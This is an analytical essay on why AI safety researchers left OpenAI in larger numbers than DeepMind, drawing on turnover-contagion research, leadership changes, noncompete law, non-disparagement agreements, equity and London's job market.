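### A study of how quitting spreads

*Turnover Contagion* (Felps, Mitchell and colleagues, 2009) tested whether people are more likely to quit when their colleagues are ready to leave. It measured "job embeddedness", which covers how well people fit their job and community, how many ties they have there, and how much they would give up by leaving.

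Their first study covered 8,663 employees in 1,037 departments of an American company that ran golf courses, clubs and resorts. The researchers surveyed the staff, averaged the embeddedness scores in each department, and recorded who left voluntarily over the next 18 months. About 23 per cent did. People whose colleagues had weak ties to the job quit more often, even after the researchers controlled for each person's own embeddedness, job satisfaction, age and length of service, and for local unemployment.

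The second study, of 234 employees at 45 branches of a bank, also asked about job hunting, such as revising a CV or going to an interview. More people were looking for other jobs at branches where embeddedness was low. Once the researchers added colleagues' job hunting to the analysis, colleagues' embeddedness no longer significantly predicted who would quit. This is consistent with the idea that people with weak ties start looking for other jobs, and their colleagues notice and begin to consider leaving too.

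When colleagues' embeddedness was one standard deviation higher, the reported annual quitting rate was 8.5 rather than 15.4 per cent at the clubs, and 4.2 rather than 12.9 per cent at the bank. The difference at the clubs may be exaggerated, because the same paper's regression coefficient, read in the usual way, implies a fall to only about 13 per cent. Felps and colleagues suspected that the effect was stronger at the bank because its branches were small and self-contained. The branches averaged about 11 employees, not many more than the seven on OpenAI's Reflection team. A later review, *The turnover contagion process*, found "abundant evidence" that departures lead to more departures.

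But neither study recorded what employees saw or heard their colleagues do, and neither measured the quality of leadership. A bad branch manager could lead all the employees to look for other jobs, even if none of them copied each other. The same problem arises at OpenAI, where researchers who left at about the same time also had the same bosses.

### Who left first, and who followed

| Episode | First to leave | Who followed | Period | Shared new employer |
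|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2020–21 | Dario Amodei | At least 11 others | December to February, where dates are known | Anthropic, for most |
| OpenAI, 2024 | William Saunders | Sutskever and Leike in May; eight more AGI safety researchers by late August | February to August | None; Leike and Schulman went to Anthropic |
| DeepMind, 2026 | Alex Turner | Bilal Chughtai and Josh Engels | Less than 11 weeks, if Chughtai left in July | None |

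The first OpenAI group evidently decided to leave together, rather than one after another in response to the announcement of Amodei's exit. They left quickly, and when OpenAI announced his exit, it said that he and several colleagues were planning a project, and lawyers were negotiating for the group. The members may still have influenced one another earlier, since people usually talk about leaving before they resign, but resignation dates can't show who first raised the idea.

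The evidence that people left because they had lost a protector is mixed. Oliver Habryka, who was outside OpenAI, understood that some safety-minded employees became less hopeful about the company after learning that Amodei was leaving. The Reflection team is the best available test, because it lost both its leader, Paul Christiano, and Daniela Amodei, who oversaw it. Four of the other six members were still at OpenAI 20 months later.

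Christiano also had far less to offer his OpenAI colleagues than the Amodeis did. In early 2022, about a year after he left, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had two research staff, Christiano and Mark Xu, and hoped to hire one or two more, according to *ARC is hiring!* Xu is not among the people known to have left OpenAI. Anthropic soon had enough money to employ a whole group. Losing a leader seems to have affected retention most when the leader could offer people jobs elsewhere.

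In 2024, by contrast, Saunders, Ryan Lowe, Daniel Kokotajlo and Cullen O'Keefe resigned before Sutskever and Leike, so they weren't following their leaders out. A shared cause, such as the board crisis or the shortage of chips, fits these early exits better.

Departures then became more frequent. Two technical researchers, Saunders and Lowe, resigned between February and mid-May, and as many as eight more left in the three and a half months after the leaders did. OpenAI also closed Superalignment within days of Leike's resignation, so a researcher who left in July could have been following Leike, giving up on the company's priorities or turning down a new assignment. Kokotajlo's impression that people gave up one by one suggests that they shared a grievance that the leaders' departure made worse, rather than that they left as a group.

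Three people resigned from one DeepMind team in less than 11 weeks, if the July date for Chughtai is right, but they did not all leave for the same reason or the same employer. Turner objected to a military contract, while Engels and Chughtai feared the speed of AI development. The close timing suggests that they may have encouraged one another to leave, but none of them is known to have said so.

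### Shane Legg and the succession at DeepMind

Legg, a DeepMind founder, has supported the company's safety researchers throughout. He was its chief scientist by 2019 and the safety team's executive sponsor by 2024, and his position did not depend on any one team leader staying. At OpenAI, the two Amodeis and Christiano left in one winter, and Sutskever and Leike resigned within hours of each other in 2024.

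DeepMind's team leaders left or changed jobs one at a time. Geoffrey Irving had already arrived from OpenAI when Leike left. Rohin Shah stayed after Irving's departure and became one of the leaders of ASAT.

Anca Dragan, another of ASAT's leaders in 2024, also ran the larger organisation it belonged to. Shah and colleagues described this organisation as including a group doing safety training for current Gemini models and another working on how AI should reflect people's differing values. Dragan has since moved to Gemini's training but remains Shah's manager. A researcher who joined ASAT in 2024 and stayed until 2026 therefore saw leaders change jobs, but still had some people around who knew the team's work.

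DeepMind's safety team also had some success influencing the company from within. Shah and colleagues wrote in 2024 that their "small team" had led Google's company-wide strategy for handling dangerous capabilities. They acknowledged that the resulting framework contained no commitments, but argued that what mattered was whether the company did the work, such as the tests it had run on Gemini 1.5. A recruitment post, *AGI Safety and Alignment Google DeepMind is hiring*, used this influence to attract staff. It argued that DeepMind was one of the most likely places to develop AGI and cared about safety, so putting safeguards in place there was especially important. People who join for that reason have a motive to stay when they disagree with leadership, provided they think they can sometimes change its decisions.

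Legg couldn't protect them from every decision they disliked, such as the Pentagon contract, and it is unconfirmed whether he opposed it internally.

Legg was still at DeepMind in mid-September 2026, when he launched an institute to broaden public discussion of AGI. CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports* quotes him as calling Amodei's proposal to slow the release of new models "worth considering". Two days earlier, Chughtai had announced that he had left, partly because the industry was moving too fast. Having a sponsor who took that worry seriously wasn't enough to keep him. None of the long-serving researchers has publicly credited Legg with their decision to stay. He probably helped, mainly by sparing the team a sudden loss of everyone senior, but the evidence for this is circumstantial.

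### Mustafa Suleyman's removal

Mustafa Suleyman, one of DeepMind's three founders, lost most of his management duties after staff accused him of bullying. He ran the applied division, which looked for practical uses of DeepMind's research in fields such as health and energy. In late 2018 Google moved the team behind one of his projects, the medical app Streams, into a new health division, and he lost day-to-day control of the project.

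DeepMind put its co-founder Mustafa Suleyman on leave in July 2019. *Google DeepMind Co-Founder Placed on Leave From AI Lab* (Giles Turner and Mark Bergen, Bloomberg, 2019) reported that this followed controversy over some of his projects. Tech Brew's *After DeepMind’s cofounder was placed on leave for bullying, Google promoted him* (2021) later gave a harsher explanation, relaying an Insider report of years of complaints about bullying and public humiliation. At least two incidents reportedly ended in confidential settlements of more than $150,000 each.

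Google and DeepMind confirmed that they had looked into concerns about Mustafa Suleyman's management style with the help of an outside lawyer. In a joint statement quoted in The Standard's *DeepMind co founder Mustafa Suleyman investigated over management style*, they said that he had undertaken training and "is not managing large teams". They would not say what the lawyer had concluded. In December 2019, Hassabis announced in *From unlikely start-up to major scientific organisation* that Suleyman was leaving for a new role at Google. He praised Suleyman's work and did not mention the complaints. By August 2021, according to Tech Brew, Suleyman was two steps below Google's chief executive.

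DeepMind's staff complained about Suleyman, which Hirschman calls using "voice", and the company eventually took most of his staff away from him. The people who had complained then had less reason to leave. DeepMind did not handle the complaints well, though, if they went on for years and Google then promoted him. At OpenAI, Altman and Brockman kept their jobs in 2020, and the Amodeis left.

The case is also a weak test of whether conflict at DeepMind drives out safety researchers. The complaints were about how Suleyman treated people, and he didn't lead the safety team, whose senior ally was Legg. He moved to DeepMind's parent company, not to a start-up that colleagues could join. Suleyman did have a role in ethics. Turner and Bergen reported that he served on a Google group that vetted particular AI projects after an earlier dispute over a Pentagon contract. No safety researcher is known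 to have given his removal as a reason for leaving.

### Exits without a quarrel, and quarrels without an exit

Some leavers, including John Schulman, Christiano and Engels, did not cite conflict with their leaders as a reason for leaving. A whole group can also leave on good terms. When Jeff Dean left Google in August 2026, three well-known colleagues, Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le, joined him. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, reported that their company, Discovery Loop, would try to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering, with money and computing power from Alphabet. Dean said that being outside a public company would leave the team freer to make decisions that weren't purely in its financial interest. He may have had private disagreements with Google, but Alphabet's investment makes a bitter split unlikely.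 A trusted senior colleague with money and an attractive project may be enough to start a group exit.

Many people at Google quarrelled publicly with its leaders but stayed. Hundreds signed the letter against the Pentagon contract, but only Turner and one other person are known to have resigned over it. At DeepMind, Andreas Kirsch and the union's organisers chose to protest rather than leave.

People who distrust their leaders but stay are easy to overlook, because journalists interview those who leave and former employees can speak more freely. The quarrels between Altman and the Amodeis became public largely because the Amodeis left and founded a famous rival. If Dario had agreed to stay when Altman visited him in late 2020, the arguments might never have come out. Similar disputes among DeepMind's leaders could have stayed private because the people involved didn't leave.

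Interviews with people who left cannot show how strongly distrust of the leadership predicts leaving, because they exclude those who stayed. Kokotajlo estimated that 14 of about 30 AGI safety staff left OpenAI in 2024. Suppose that 12 of the 14 distrusted the leadership. If 12 of the 16 who stayed did too, then half of the distrustful staff left, compared with a third of the others (two of six), and distrust would explain only a little. If only four of those who stayed were distrustful, then 75 per cent of the distrustful staff left, compared with 14 per cent of the others, and distrust would be a very strong predictor of leaving. No survey of those who stayed is known.

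## Pay, contracts, location and rival employers

Researchers who distrust their managers need another job and a contract that lets them take it. OpenAI's researchers in San Francisco usually had both. Jan Leike's last day at OpenAI was 16 May 2024, and he had a job at Anthropic within two weeks. A researcher leaving DeepMind in London might have had to wait up to a year to join a rival, and before about 2023 would probably have had to move abroad as well. These differences could have produced a gap in retention even if the two companies had treated their safety teams equally well.

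### Noncompete clauses in California and England

A noncompete clause bars a former employee from joining or founding a competing business for a stated time. California voids these clauses. *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Noncompete Experiment* (Marx, Strumsky and Fleming, 2008) traces the rule to 1865. California courts have also stopped companies from avoiding it by writing another state's law into the contract.

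English judges were once just as hostile to noncompete clauses. In 1414 an employer asked a court to keep his former clothes dyer from working in the same town for six months, and the judge threatened the employer with jail. Today a noncompete is unenforceable unless the employer can show it is reasonable, according to the Department for Business and Trade's *Working paper on options for reform of non-compete clauses in employment contracts* (2025). Courts are likely to accept one longer than 12 months only in exceptional circumstances. But many workers obey even a weak clause, because whoever loses in court generally pays the other side's legal costs. About 5 million employees in Great Britain have a noncompete, typically lasting around six months.

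DeepMind's noncompete clauses are at the long end of that range. Slashdot's *Google DeepMind Has a Weapon in the AI Talent Wars* cites a Business Insider report in which four unnamed former employees said that some UK staff could not work for a competitor for up to 12 months. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*, puts the period at six to 12 months and reports that researchers receive their normal salaries during that time. Google said it used the clauses "selectively" to protect its legitimate interests, according to TechSpot. One former employee called a year "forever in AI", and others had missed out on jobs at start-ups that wouldn't wait.

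It is unconfirmed whether the safety team's contracts include these noncompete clauses, or whether DeepMind used them in the team's early years. Leike moved from DeepMind to OpenAI around the start of 2021 with no sign of a long wait, so he probably had no noncompete or DeepMind didn't enforce it. Alex Turner, who resigned in 2026, seems to have worked in San Francisco, where a noncompete would have been void.

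The law may have mattered most for the Anthropic split. Dario Amodei's group left OpenAI in the winter of 2020–21, and by May 2021 Anthropic had announced $124 million in funding. If 12-month clauses had been enforceable, most of the group could not have started work at Anthropic until the following winter. They might have waited, especially on full pay, but a year's delay would have made it harder to raise money and keep the group together.

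British governments have talked about restricting noncompetes since 2016, but the law has not changed since DeepMind's safety team started. In May 2023 ministers promised a three-month limit but never legislated for it. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced on 9 October 2026 that the government would restrict the clauses by law, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *PM Announces Plans To Restrict The Use Of Non-competes* (2026). The Budget that followed gave no details. In *No Further Details Of Non-compete Reform Proposals Included In Budget* (2026), the same firm expects the government to set out its full position in early 2027, before any legislation.

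Burnham complained that workers were "held back and unpaid". DeepMind reportedly pays departing staff, so a rule that only required pay would change little for them. A short time limit would help them more, unless DeepMind replaced its non-compete clauses with long notice periods. Some British employers did this after the 2023 promise, according to Mondaq's *Government Announces Reform To Non-competes In Employment Contracts* (2026).

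### What happened when Michigan allowed noncompetes

California differs from other places in many ways besides its law, so a simple comparison can't show how much noncompetes reduce job changes. Michigan provides better evidence. It had banned noncompetes since 1905, but its legislature repealed the ban in March 1985 while reforming competition law. The repeal was apparently an accident; a local lawyer told Marx and colleagues, "We backed our way into it."

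The study used patents to follow 98,468 inventors who had worked in Michigan or in one of ten other states that did not enforce noncompetes. It counted a job change when an inventor's successive patents belonged to different companies. It then compared the change in job mobility in Michigan after 1985 with the change in the other states, so that a national trend would not look like an effect of the law. Job changes became more common in all of these states, but the increase was smaller in Michigan.

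The repeal lowered the rate at which inventors outside the car industry changed jobs by an estimated 19.8 per cent. It lowered the remaining rate by a further 12.4 per cent for inventors who were one standard deviation more specialised than average, and by a further 11.0 per cent for those whose work built on their own employer's patents one standard deviation more than average. Narrow specialists are affected more because most of the companies that want their skills compete with their employer.

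These percentages come from a January 2008 draft. The abstract of the published version, *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (2009), also reports that noncompetes reduce mobility but gives no percentage, so the final estimate may differ.

The draft's figures give a rough estimate of how noncompetes might have affected retention at OpenAI. If the rate of leaving is multiplied by 0.802, a retention rate of R becomes R to the power of 0.802. By Daniel Kokotajlo's count, OpenAI kept about 16 of its 30 AGI safety staff, or 53 per cent, during the first eight months of 2024. With the Michigan effect it would have kept about 18, or 60 per cent, and about 20 if all 30 were also one standard deviation above average on both of the other measures. By the same calculation, the Reflection team's retention would have been 64 per cent instead of 57, or 70 per cent with all three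 effects.

| Group | Actual retention | With the general Michigan effect | With all three effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection team, about 20 months from the end of 2020 | 57% | 64% | 70% |
| OpenAI's AGI safety staff, January to August 2024 | 53% | 60% | 67% |

So noncompetes might have prevented between two and four of the 14 departures in 2024. That may be an overestimate, because OpenAI fired at least two of the researchers who left that year, and a noncompete wouldn't have stopped anyone from joining a nonprofit or a government. The estimate could also be too low, because AI moves much faster than most industries did in 1985, so a year away sets a researcher back further. According to Nolan, SignalFire put the retention of recent hires at 67 per cent for OpenAI as a whole and 78 per cent for DeepMind. The general effect of noncompetes would close about half of that gap.

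Noncompetes can also drive people away. *Regional disadvantage* (Marx, Singh and Fleming, 2015) found that after Michigan began enforcing them, skilled workers moved to states that did not. The effect was strongest among those whose work was more collaborative and had more impact. Some DeepMind staff have considered moving to California to avoid the clauses, according to TechSpot. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that 13 of the AlphaFold2 paper's 29 authors have left DeepMind despite the clauses.

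A better test would compare DeepMind's safety researchers in London with those in California. The two groups have the same employer and much the same leaders, but only the London staff can have enforceable noncompetes. DeepMind has not published retention figures by office.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI used a contract that restricted what employees could say after they left, rather than where they could work, as a noncompete does. Kelsey Piper revealed it in Vox in May 2024, the week Leike and Ilya Sutskever resigned. Willison (2024) quotes her report that the agreement forbade former employees from ever criticising OpenAI or acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign the agreement, or broke it, could lose all their vested equity.

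Vested equity is the stake in a company that an employee has already earned. It often makes up most of a technology worker's pay, and people accept lower salaries to get it (Business Insider, *Despite recent apologies and reassurances, documents leaked to Vox show OpenAI pressured*, 2024). OpenAI's agreement therefore put at risk pay that people had already earned, which Piper thought was likely worth millions of dollars.

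Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He admitted that its exit documents had contained the provision, said he hadn't known about it, and called himself "genuinely embarrassed", according to *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed. It also released most of them from their promise not to criticise it, Bloomberg reported in *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). The release seems to have covered only agreements that bound just the employee, so if OpenAI and Anthropic's founders had promised not to criticise each other, as Piper suspected, that promise may still have been in force.

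The threat could silence people even if OpenAI never carried it out. Suppose a former employee held $2 million in vested equity and thought there was a 10 per cent chance that a critical post would cost them all of it. The expected cost of posting would then be $200,000.

This probably had little effect on whether people left, because they could keep their equity by signing. It had more effect on what they said publicly about why they left. Before the release, the people most likely to speak were those aggrieved enough to risk a fortune, such as Kokotajlo. People with milder complaints had good reason to stay silent or say something polite. Anyone reading their statements in early 2024 would have underestimated how many leavers were unhappy, and might also have thought the unhappy ones were all as alarmed as Kokotajlo.

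Silence doesn't prove someone had a complaint, though. Cullen O'Keefe, who left in April 2024, said he had no such obligation to OpenAI, and his reasons for leaving are still unconfirmed. Todor Markov, who left by late August, explained in a court declaration in April 2025 why he had lost trust. People may wait for a suitable occasion to speak, or may not want to discuss a former employer at all.

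### DeepMind's lifetime clause

DeepMind's contracts contained a similar restriction, which attracted little attention until the autumn of 2026. Sofia Liguori, a former employee, told the BBC that she had ignored her contract to speak against Google's military work. UK staff then checked their own contracts and found that these barred them for life from criticising the company. NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks* reports this, citing *The Washington Post*, which had reviewed the contracts. Dozens of employees discussed the clause on an internal messaging platform, where some posted an emoji reading "1984".

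A Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against former employees. Google also said it had recently removed the lifetime restriction from new hires' contracts, but staff wanted the company to remove it from existing contracts too. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026) reports that staff feared the clause could silence warnings about AI safety. British law protects whistleblowers who speak in the public interest, but an employee may not know whether a particular remark qualifies.

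DeepMind has no known penalty as severe as OpenAI's threat to vested equity. But its employees accepted the restriction when they took the job, whereas people leaving OpenAI knew they were signing something unusual. A clause that few people notice can't do much to silence them, though it may have silenced some of the more careful employees, and nobody can tell how many.

DeepMind's lifetime non-disparagement clause weakens one of the apparent contrasts between the companies. Leike, Pedro Ortega, Geoffrey Irving, Richard Ngo and Jonathan Uesato are not known to have complained about DeepMind after leaving it. Their silence would be decent evidence that they left on good terms if they had been free to complain. Bilal Chughtai and Josh Engels warned about the whole industry in 2026, and neither is known to have attacked Google in particular. That may be exactly what they thought, but a person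 bound by the clause would also avoid singling out Google. Turner criticised Google at length, but the clause has come to light only in UK contracts, so he may not have been bound by it.

### Start-up shares and Google shares

A DeepMind researcher with vested Google shares can sell them on any trading day, and loses only unvested shares by leaving. OpenAI's shares have no public market, so its employees can usually sell them only when the company arranges a sale. Until then, an employee may hold valuable shares but lack the cash to live on for a year while looking for the right job.

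Employees may stay because they expect a share sale soon, particularly if they fear that the company will treat former employees less well. Once they have sold their shares, they can afford to leave, take a lower salary at a nonprofit or start a company, so departures should cluster after sales. Whether OpenAI's safety staff followed this pattern is unconfirmed.

A rising share price also makes it expensive to leave. An employee with $500,000 in unvested shares would give up $1.5 million by leaving after the company's value tripled. OpenAI's value has risen enormously, so its safety researchers should have had a stronger financial reason to stay than DeepMind's, yet they left in larger numbers. Pay may have reduced departures from OpenAI, but it can hardly explain why there were so many.

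The exception is a move to a younger start-up, which might grow even faster. The people who joined Anthropic in 2021 gave up future OpenAI shares but could get a larger stake in the new company. OpenAI later offered some researchers more than $2 million in bonuses and at least $20 million in extra equity to stop them from joining Sutskever's start-up, according to a Reuters report that Nolan cites. Whether any safety researchers got such offers is unconfirmed.

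Some of DeepMind's engineers now want shares in its rivals. Nolan reports that among researchers and advanced engineers who had left DeepMind in the previous 12 months, 25 per cent went to Anthropic, 21 per cent to Meta and 14 per cent to OpenAI. The three safety researchers who resigned in 2026 did not join any of these companies.

Money also does not explain Leike's move from OpenAI to Anthropic well. Lazzaro (2024) pointed out in *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages* that his new job was almost identical to his old one. Lazzaro thought a company's commitment to safety was becoming one of the things that attract staff. If so, the labour market and the treatment of safety overlap as explanations. Anthropic gave Leike an easy way to leave, but it attracted him partly because he thought OpenAI had neglected his work.

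### New employers in London

By the end of 2021, an alignment researcher leaving OpenAI could go to Anthropic, Redwood Research or Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center without moving far. DeepMind's researchers in London had few comparable choices apart from universities. Moving to California would have meant leaving friends and perhaps a partner's job, and Felps and colleagues found that such ties make people less likely to quit.

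Departures from OpenAI partly caused this difference. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic and the Alignment Research Center, so neither was an alternative employer when its founders decided to leave. Both may have made it easier for others to leave later. Leike and John Schulman went to Anthropic in 2024, when it was already a large company with its own alignment research.

Researchers in London had more employers to choose from after about 2023, when the British government set up what is now the AI Security Institute and Anthropic opened an office there. A government body doesn't compete with Google, so a noncompete probably wouldn't stop a DeepMind researcher from joining it. Commercial rivals also grew. Nolan reports that, by Zeki's count, DeepMind made 49 per cent of the hires of researchers and advanced engineers in Europe, the Middle East and Africa in 2022–23, but only 18.6 per cent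 in 2025–26. David Silver, a leading DeepMind researcher, left to found a London start-up that raised $1.1 billion in its first large funding round.

If DeepMind's safety researchers had stayed mainly because they lacked alternatives, more of them should have left once these employers appeared.

| Period | Safety employers in or near London | Known departures from DeepMind's safety team |
|---|---|---|
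| 2016–2022 | DeepMind; few others outside universities | Leike and Ngo; possibly Ortega, Irving and Uesato |
| 2023–2025 | Also the AI Security Institute and Anthropic | None with a confirmed date; possibly Ortega, Irving and Uesato |
| 2026, to early October | The same, with more commercial rivals | Turner, Engels and Chughtai |

The known departures don't show a clear rise in 2023. At least two people, and perhaps five, left in the first period, when the team probably never had more than about 26 members. At most three of the known leavers left in the second period, when the team nearly doubled. Three are known to have left in 2026, which would be 6 to 10 per cent of the team if it were still its 2024 size of 30 to 50. None of them is known to have joined one of the new London employers.

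The table leaves out anyone who left without a public statement, and a researcher who moved to the AI Security Institute would have had no reason to complain publicly. People also take time to respond to new opportunities, so the full effect of London's new employers may not yet be visible. But OpenAI lost nearly half of its AGI safety staff in 2024, and DeepMind has had no known loss on that scale, although its researchers also had other places to work that year.
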